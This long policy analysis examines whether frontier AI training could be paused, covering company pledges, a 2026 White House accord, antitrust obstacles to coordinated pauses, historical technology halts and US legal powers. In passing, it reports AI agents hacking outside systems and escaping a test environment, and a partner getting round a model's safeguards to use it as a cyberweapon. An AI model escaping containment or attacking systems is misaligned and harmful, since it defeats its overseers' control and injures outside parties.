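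David Sacks thinks the companies need no help to stop. Within about a day of Amodei's first essay, he replied that if they did not want superintelligence, they could simply "agree not to build it". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he accused the companies of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed any approval process that would override product liability, the law that makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. In a Bloomberg interview on 14 September, summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), he said that making a safe product is a basic duty that companies should not trade for legal waivers. He was open to narrow rules on transparency and audits, provided the auditors were independent of the AI companies.

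He is right that any single company may slow down without asking anyone. Liability also has an advantage over voluntary caution because it applies to every rival at once. From 9 December the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software, so an injured person will not have to prove that the developer was careless. But a court can award damages only after the harm, and the invented example above shows how weakly this deters a trillion-dollar company from risking a twenty-trillion-dollar accident. Liability also does not compensate a company for the customers it loses while it waits. Sacks tells the companies to "agree", but that is the one step that is legally risky, because an agreement among competitors not to build a product looks much like the cartel he objects to.

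### What companies have promised

Company promises to pause have been vague or conditional. In 2023 Google DeepMind published a post about testing for dangerous capabilities, but *Coordinated Pausing* points out that the post set no thresholds and contained no explicit commitment to pause.

Anthropic went further in June 2026, in an essay on AI that designs its own successors. It wrote that if there were systems for checking on other companies, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" as long as other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, under a deal that specified what starts the pause, what ends it and who judges. No such deal exists, so the promise does not yet require Anthropic to slow down. In his November essay, Amodei made a promise without that condition,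 saying "we would stop" if he and his colleagues came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. He gives no test for this, and the only judges are the people who run the company.

The companies' actions are a little more encouraging. Anthropic delayed a run, and OpenAI stopped training the model involved in the Hugging Face attack. On 29 September Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu also describes a New York Times report from the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. These cases suggest that companies will accept delays of weeks, mostly after something has gone wrong. No frontier company is known to have accepted a delay long enough to make it lose its position.

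That same Tuesday, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. The accord asks for four layers of control over frontier models:

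1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that problems get fixed.

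None of the layers sets a condition under which a company must stop training or hold a model back. A board committee could order a stop to fix a problem, but the order would apply only to its own company, which would then fall behind its competitors. The accord creates no legal duties, although it states that laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding", Amodei called it "a start", and Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

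The accord may help a little with accidents that a company would itself want to avoid, because its managers will hear about problems sooner, but it does not reduce what a company would lose by stopping alone. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and competition law applies to such meetings between competitors.

### Why an agreement to stop may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever their justification. Agreements to limit output or fix prices are the standard examples. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

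Most safety cooperation carries less antitrust risk than a coordinated pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) covers joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources, none of which requires a company to produce less. In a June 2026 article, Felstead describes a coordinated pause as possibly the most valuable form of cooperation and the one most likely to cause antitrust trouble.

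How much trouble a coordinated pause runs into depends on its design. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes the most detailed one. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, and other developers are told and stop work on similar models. They also restrict access to similar models already in use and hold back related research papers. The failed model's developer then isolates it, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards. Everyone resumes once the model passes a test, which may be harder than the one it failed. The paper doesn't specify how similar a model must be to be paused, or how dangerous a model must be to fail.

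They describe four versions of the scheme, and the legal risk below follows the analysis by Felstead.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Who decides when to resume | Risk under US competition law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure, after developers publish their test results | Each developer | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers, with penalties | The developers together | High; a court could find it illegal per se |
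| Mutual auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor | The auditor | In between |
| Required pausing | A law that obliges developers to test and pause | A regulator | Little, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest approach to start but also the weakest. Developers test their own models and may design the tests so that the models pass, and a single company that ignores the pressure to pause could cause severe harm. A contract binds companies more firmly, though a company could still pay the penalty and carry on. Alaga and Schuett think the mutual auditor comes closest to being both useful and achievable, but they prefer a legal requirement in the long run.

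They also suggest that separate contracts with an outside body, such as the industry's Frontier Model Forum, would avoid the antitrust problem, though they admit they are not experts in antitrust law. Felstead is more doubtful. Under a mutual auditor, one company's failed test still stops another company's product, even if each company has its own contract. More broadly, the commitment, notification, checking and penalties that make a pause hold are also evidence in court that the companies had an agreement.

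Legal suspicion of such pauses has some basis, because a leading company could trigger one dishonestly to keep challengers from catching up, or a trailing company could do so to catch up itself. Alaga and Schuett raise both possibilities and recommend transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might look more favorably on a monitored pause that starts only after a failed test, because the risks are so much larger. But a company's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue regardless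 of the federal government's position. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar prohibition and also makes the forbidden agreement void.

*Coordinated Pausing* advises developers who want to stay within the law to commit to pausing independently, without discussing it with one another, and to pass information through auditors or regulators. It also advises them not to punish companies that stay out. In September 2026 the companies did something close to the opposite, and a lawsuit followed within a week.

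Four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on 18 September, seeking triple damages and an injunction on behalf of a larger class. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, but they do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs say the pact was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains how the complaint uses the companies' own words. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

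The complaint contains no internal documents, and public statements that slowing down would be good may not amount to an agreement to slow down. Working together could mean sharing test results instead. The plaintiffs would also have to show that a slowdown had harmed them. No ruling had been reported by early December. Even if the case fails, it gives company lawyers a concrete reason for caution.

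### Requests for an exemption

By early December, neither Congress nor any federal agency had granted AI companies an antitrust exemption. The companies had asked Congress and federal agencies for broad protection that would let them coordinate a slowdown (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The administration called this "moat-digging", implying that the companies wanted a barrier against smaller rivals. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Outside the administration, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

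Antitrust specialists mostly reject an exemption too, but many would accept something smaller. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of them whether an agreement to slow AI for safety needs special protection. Virtually nobody wanted Congress to write an exemption. The most common answer was that existing law, with guidance from the agencies, is enough. One respondent pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that if agencies could excuse lost competition for safety, they would soon excuse it for other fashionable goals. The answers are anonymous, and the Chamber does not say how many people replied, so they show the range of expert views better than how widely each is held.

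A company can already seek guidance by describing a plan to the Justice Department and asking for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. Felstead proposed in Lawfare in March that the department and the FTC issue guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. The two agencies have since opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and several respondents have asked for protection for AI safety work. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). None of this would fully protect a pause, because consumers or a state attorney general could sue even if the Justice Department had issued a favorable letter.

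An exemption from Congress could prevent lawsuits over an agreement to pause, but it would only permit companies to agree. Zuckerberg rejected the July letter, and an exemption would not oblige Meta to join a pause arranged by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A law ordering every frontier developer to stop at a stated danger threshold would bind Meta too, and the companies would no longer need an agreement that could get them sued. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

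## Technologies that market economies have halted before

In 1946 Congress took nuclear material out of private hands, and for the next eight years no American company could own a power reactor. Since then, governments in market economies have stopped funding risky virus experiments, banned human cloning and ended the production of CFCs, which were used in most kitchen refrigerators. Biologists also once paused some of their own research without a law requiring it. Most of these restrictions held, but in most cases companies had little to lose. The CFC ban threatened the most business, but companies could sell substitutes.

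### Nuclear material in government hands

The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* went further than most AI proposals do. It gave a new government body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country. Nobody else could produce these materials or own a plant for producing them, with an exception for research facilities too small to yield enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Existing owners lost title to their material in return for "just compensation". Congress also revoked patents on producing the material or using it in weapons, again with compensation, and assigned the Federal Bureau of Investigation to investigate violations.

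A company that wanted to use atomic energy commercially needed a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. Before the Commission could license a new kind of use, it had to report to Congress on the likely social, political, economic and international effects, then wait until Congress had been in session for 90 days. Congress could forbid the activity during that time. Research needed no licence, but researchers had to get most of their material from the Commission, which could not give anyone enough for a bomb.

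The US ban on private ownership of reactors and nuclear fuel ended in stages. A 1954 Act let companies own and run reactors under licence, while the government continued to own the fuel. Private ownership of fuel became legal only in August 1964. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964), President Lyndon Johnson said that requiring government ownership was no longer appropriate for a growing civilian industry. The ban had lasted eight years for reactors and eighteen for fuel, and the government lifted it because it wanted a nuclear industry, not because companies had found a way round it.

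The Act is a badly flawed precedent for a pause because the government kept building bombs. The United States had a handful in 1946 and tens of thousands by the mid-1960s. The Act did not hold back other countries either. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies, and Britain followed in 1952. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Toby Ord concludes from the Soviet spying that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos, where the first bomb was designed, would leave rival AI teams close behind.

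The Act is more useful as a model for controlling an input. Like enriched uranium, AI chips can be made in only a few plants, and a large project needs many of them. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that would move every large cluster of chips into monitored data centres and track production so that new chips go nowhere else. The state wouldn't need to own the chips. In 1946, Congress took little from private investors because the government had already paid for nearly all the plants, which companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide ran under contract. But private companies own most AI chips, and compensating them for a seizure could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

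Critics of the nuclear analogy also point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the economy and is harder to detect. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still worth making, because it is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

### Biologists who paused their own work

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, which then copied it. The usual bacterium was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. On 26 July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking colleagues worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including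 those that cause cancer, to DNA that can replicate by itself in bacteria. The signatories acknowledged that the risks were potential rather than demonstrated.

The scientists who called for a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments had no means of enforcing it, and many other scientists protested. Even so, the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed. It lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the work under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. They set a level of physical containment for each type of experiment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and showers.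 Some experiments also required bacteria weakened so that only one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

Congress and the states considered laws on the research but passed none. The NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored the guidelines, and companies without NIH money complied voluntarily, according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025). The rules also had influence abroad. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the European Molecular Biology Organization as a key actor in drawing up guidelines on both sides of the ocean. Within a few years experience suggested that the dangers were small, and the NIH loosened the rules.

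The moratorium offers only limited encouragement to anyone who wants AI companies to restrain themselves, because it was narrow and there was no industry yet. It did not cover the work with the clearest commercial promise, putting ordinary animal genes into bacteria to make products such as insulin. Berg's letter asked only that scientists not undertake such experiments "lightly". *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi 2025) traces what happened as an industry formed. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium. The named inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed the letter. In February 1975 a Stanford official reported discussions about how other scientists would see the university's motives, since it was also advising them to "go slow". Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech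 in April 1976. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new safety rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

Scientists competing to make discoveries first kept to voluntary restraint for seven months, and a serious breach came once commercial rewards were in sight. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "pause button" for large training runs, likewise considers voluntary measures for AI useful for early coordination but too weak to withstand the economic and political rewards of defecting.

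Forty years after Berg's letter, the American government used research money more directly. On 17 October 2014, according to the health department (HHS), it stopped releasing new money for projects that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. These were gain-of-function studies, which the government's 2014 policy statement (U.S. government) defines as research that improves a pathogen's ability to cause disease. Two groups had drawn press attention to such work in 2012 by altering the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread between mammals. Akst, in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, links the pause to a handful of safety lapses at federal laboratories.

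BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that officials expected to finish in 2015 the policy review behind the pause in federal funding for some pathogen research. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, once HHS had a procedure for vetting individual projects. A pause that ends when officials finish a policy can therefore last two years longer than expected. President Trump ordered another suspension of funding in May 2025. A funding pause also stops only those who depend on the money. The government could only ask privately funded laboratories to join, and frontier AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers.

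### Cloned and edited children

After Scottish scientists announced Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries banned human reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby with the same genes as an existing person. Britain made it a crime in 2001, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The United States has no federal ban, but President Clinton barred federal funding for it in 1997 and several states passed their own bans. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child.

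Germline editing makes changes to the genes of eggs, sperm or embryos that later generations inherit. Some countries had banned it by the 1990s, before CRISPR, a precise and cheap editing tool, made it practical. In 2015 leading biologists called on researchers to hold off. According to *Trust in Science*, a 2017 paper on the proposed ban, some of them had also led the 1970s call to pause some recombinant DNA experiments, and they presented the 1975 Asilomar conference on that research as the start of the same discussion. Since the end of 2015, the US Congress has used a clause in its annual spending laws to prevent the Food and Drug Administration from reviewing any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

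The ban is known to have failed once. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines prohibited this but carried no specific criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime in itself.

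One scientist with a small team broke a nearly worldwide norm, and the rest of the world learned of it after the twins were born. The punishment and outrage seem to have deterred others. The harm was limited because the violation affected only a few children. If a single superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe, a ban on AI would be inadequate even if it were broken just as rarely.

Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that genetic modification of humans would make a country more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues it. She is impressed that countries hold back without any explicit agreement. But the commercial temptation is easy to overstate, because few people want a cloned child, and parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened instead. The bans also aim mainly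 at births, and several countries let laboratories edit embryos for research. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on releasing new models while companies continued to train them. Such a ban wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping their test environment in July 2026.

### CFCs and the companies that could replace them

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and expanded insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which screens out harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Under the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As evidence of the damage grew, governments tightened the terms. Industrial countries had to end production by 1996, except for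 a few essential uses such as asthma inhalers, and developing countries had until 2010.

National governments enforced the phase-out with quotas, licences and, in the United States, a tax. The parties also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, and a common fund helped poorer countries convert their factories. The Protocol is still in force. Gan counts it among the agreements that rival powers reached, with nearly every country taking part and terms that the parties could check. The main known violation came to light in 2018, when atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. A hidden training run leaves no evidence comparable to the traces of a large CFC-11 release in the air, though a large data centre is hard to conceal.

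American industry estimated in the 1980s that equipment worth some $135 billion depended on CFCs. The phase-out was bearable partly because it restricted production and trade, so people could keep using their refrigerators. It also helped that DuPont, the largest producer, could make substitutes and expected to sell them at higher prices. Once it had a replacement, DuPont stood to gain from a ban that applied to every competitor.

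A pause on training could also leave existing models in use, but AI companies have no safer product to offer in place of a stronger model. A training method that demonstrably produced safe models would be such a product, and a company that owned one might well lobby for a ban on everything else. A large company's self-interest helped bring about the ban on CFCs. David Sacks already suspects a similar motive in AI, saying that Amodei's plan suits only giant companies.

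### Encryption, which the government failed to contain

In the early 1990s American law classed strong encryption software as a munition. Anyone in the United States could use it, but companies needed a licence to export it. The software they could freely sell abroad had keys of only 40 bits, which allows 2⁴⁰ possible keys, or about a trillion. In 1995 a French researcher used computers at his institute to crack a message from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days by trying possible keys. The same search would take 2⁸⁸ times as long with a 128-bit key.

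The Clinton administration also tried to influence domestic encryption. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which would scramble telephone calls while two government agencies held keys to unscramble them. Using the chip was voluntary, and very few people did. A year later the researcher Matt Blaze showed how to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access.

Meanwhile Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program, PGP, had been circulating abroad since 1991. The government investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996. His supporters published the source code as a printed book, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to recreate the software. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export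 consumer products with keys of any length after a single review.

The policy delayed strong encryption somewhat, leaving many products abroad with weak keys for most of the decade, but it did not contain the technology. Competent programmers lived all over the world, copies cost nothing, and online shops and banks needed strong encryption to do business. Algorithms and published model weights are just as easy to copy, but the chips for a frontier training run cannot be copied like software. The encryption case is therefore a better argument against trying to recall models already in circulation than against controlling compute, at least until algorithms improve so much that a small cluster is enough for such a run.

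### The cases compared

| Case | Commercial value at the time | Capable actors | Visibility of violations | Substitute | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material, 1946–64 | Low; power reactors were years away | One state in 1946, three by 1952 | High for large plants | Coal and oil | Private production and ownership; the state continued development |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Low but rising | A small but growing number of laboratories | Low | Other experiments | Two types of research |
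| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Very low | Few specialised laboratories | High for federal grants, low elsewhere | Some safer methods | New federally funded research |
| Cloning and germline editing, since the 1990s | Modest | Many clinics and laboratories | Low until a birth becomes public | Embryo screening, for most parents | Mainly use |
| CFCs, since 1987 | High | A limited number of chemical companies | Fairly high, with a delay | Yes | Production; existing equipment stayed in use |
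| Strong encryption, until 2000 | High and rising | Programmers in dozens of countries | Very low | None that was secure | Export only, and not for long |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Very high | A handful of companies, with others not far behind | High for large data centres, low for algorithms | Existing models, in part | Nothing yet; most proposals would stop training |

Frontier AI, like nuclear material and CFCs, depends on a few producers and on things that inspectors can count. But it is more like encryption in that it is commercially valuable and its software is easy to copy. None of the successful cases stopped development of a product that was already very profitable and had no full substitute.

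### How often people hold back

Several researchers have looked for other historical examples that might come closer. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists dozens of technologies that were delayed or abandoned. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because new weapons are more memorable than those that were never built. They also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

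A long list like this is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Maas described the longer version, with about 160 candidate cases, as preliminary and said that many needed much more analysis. Some of the published examples have little to do with danger. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine and better for touring, but poor batteries explain it at least as well. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as risky. The list also can't be used to estimate how often restraint succeeds, because there is no matching count of technologies that people feared and built anyway.

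Grace puts more weight on the value people gave up. She notes that the FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought". She also points out that a machine likely to destroy its owner is worthless to the owner, so there is no economic pressure to build it. That is true if the owner agrees about the danger, but a company that puts the risk at 5% and the profit at trillions of dollars may still think its model is valuable.

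Her colleagues then studied three cases in more detail. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on Jeffrey Heninger's research into nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering, which could cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Geoengineering might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, yet opposition from climate scientists and campaigners has stopped even small experiments. Across the three cases, social norms were most effective when enforceable rules backed them. Regulators tended to refuse permission because the public blames them for disasters and gives them little credit for successes.

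AI Impacts acknowledges that the comparison between geoengineering and AI is weak on who would profit. Everyone benefits from cooler summers, but no company can charge for them, so even a trillion-dollar gain to society may give no one in particular a reason to pursue it. AI companies charge their customers directly, and the group expects them to capture value more easily than the builders of nuclear plants could. It adds that the taboo on geoengineering worked in a small research community at an early stage, while many people have already staked their careers on AI.

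Maas is cautious about AI for similar reasons. Countries have found it easier to hold back alone when a project was long and uncertain with no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI has had profitable uses at every step, and several companies control it. Public dislike has probably changed the most since he wrote, judging by the poll published with the 2025 statement on superintelligence. Even MIRI's proposal for a worldwide halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), concedes that bans "are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies". It asks governments to make an exception for superintelligence on the grounds that it is uniquely dangerous.

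### Money already invested

Investors had put little money into recombinant DNA when Berg wrote his letter, and hardly any into cloning people. AI companies and their backers, by contrast, have spent hundreds of billions of dollars. If large investments always prevented a halt, these precedents would not help us judge whether frontier AI can be paused.

Italy and Germany both closed working nuclear plants that could have sold electricity for years. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the country then closed its reactors. Germany decided to close its own in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, and shut down the last three in April 2023. The German government agreed to pay the plants' owners about €2.4 billion in compensation. Both countries could get electricity from other sources, and in both cases a disaster abroad had frightened voters.

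A pause can affect money already spent differently from profits still expected. A company does not recover the cost of a data centre by training a more dangerous model than it needs. If the rule lets it continue to serve customers, it can keep earning from the building and chips, much as owners of old CFC refrigerators kept using them after 1996. A halt that switched off the chips would be closer to the German closures, and owners would expect compensation. Unlike refrigerator owners, though, AI investors have also paid for the prospect of a much stronger technology, and no effective rule can protect that.

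Halting a technology can also take too long. Industrial countries took more than eight years after signing the Montreal Protocol to end CFC production, and Germany took twelve years to close its last reactors. In Gan's scenario, most of the danger falls in the last three months of the run-up. Governments could not negotiate compensation or write a new licensing law in three months, so they would need the powers to stop training in place beforehand.

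## The legal powers to stop a training run

No American statute expressly lets an official order a company to stop training an AI model. The federal government has strong powers over chips and over technology that reaches foreigners, and in June 2026 it used export law to take two of Anthropic's models off the market within hours. But a training run takes place inside one company, usually before anyone outside has seen the model, and most existing powers apply only to cross-border transfers, sales or injuries to customers.

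### Powers the government already has

Export controls have had the most effect so far. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before goods, software or technology go abroad, and it has used this power to keep advanced chips out of China. Its rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). To act quickly, the department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public comment.

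*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between a model's weights, its answers and remote use of it, any of which such a letter might cover. The weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself, but ordinary customers never receive them. Some answers might count too, if they contain information needed to build a controlled item such as cyberattack software. Remote use is the weakest fit. Export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend them to remote access.

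A company that trains a model with American staff on its own chips in Texas exports nothing. An export order could still disrupt a run with foreign staff, because a control on the weights would shut out every employee who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. Rozenshtein warns that these employees may include the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. A president could use this power to stop a Chinese laboratory from renting American chips. To use it against an American company's training run, the government would have to show that the threat comes largely from abroad and find some foreign interest in the run. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that an amendment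 to the statute protects "informational materials", which may include models and their answers.

The Supreme Court read IEEPA narrowly in February 2026, when it struck down President Trump's tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. The statute lists nine things a president may do about foreign commerce, and tariffs are not among them, according to the case summary on Oyez. The list includes prohibiting transactions, so a president can still block a foreign deal, but judges are now less likely to find unlisted powers in the Act.

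The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, covers chips and data centres. It lets the president make companies fill government orders first and allocate scarce materials and facilities for national defence. In principle the government could order so much computing for itself that little remained for training. But Congress wrote the Act to secure industrial production, and a court would probably object to an order whose real purpose was to prevent it. The Act has been more useful for gathering information. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

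Section 708 of the same Act could help with a voluntary pause. It allows the president to sponsor agreements between competitors to meet a threat to national defence, and it gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it for medical supplies in 2020. It would make a case like *Buist v. Anthropic* harder to win, but it would not require anyone to join, and neither would the exemption the companies asked for.

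Consumer-protection law mainly covers products on sale. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, and against practices likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. It has made several companies delete models trained on improperly obtained data, so its remedies can apply to models as well as advertisements. It could easily bring a case against a company that promised outside testing and then skipped it. But a private training run has no customers to deceive, so the commission's best argument would be that unreleased models can also injure outsiders, as OpenAI's did in July, though the victims there were companies rather than consumers.

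### The June 2026 case

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and officials began to talk about reviewing models before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting them "just like an FDA drug", Just Security reported. Trump planned to sign an order in May, but according to Lawfare, phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders stopped the signing ceremony hours before it began. Twelve days later, on 2 June, he signed a version that cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days before release to 30.

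Executive Order 14409 tells national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model is powerful enough to qualify for early government access. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy describes this process as voluntary only on paper. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing for developing or releasing models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, treats that clause as ending the idea of "an FDA for AI", but notes that a mandatory regime would need such a benchmark.

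Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that on 10 June Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing of frontier models. Two days later, the Commerce Department sent his company, Anthropic, a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

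Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Anthropic was also fighting the Defense Department in court over an attempt to label the company a supply chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* judged the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold.

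The legal basis was also shaky. Harvard Law Review's essay notes that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to all foreigners. The department also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. Under its own 2016 rule, "potential access" to a technology does not count as releasing it, and someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or code. The department could answer that foreign laboratories can partly copy a model by training on its replies (distillation). But people can also reconstruct source code from a compiled program, with difficulty, and the export rules don't treat sharing the compiled program with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

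A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. About a week later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in a post that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Both models were back by 1 July. The shutdown lasted 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. No court is known to have ruled on whether the order was lawful.

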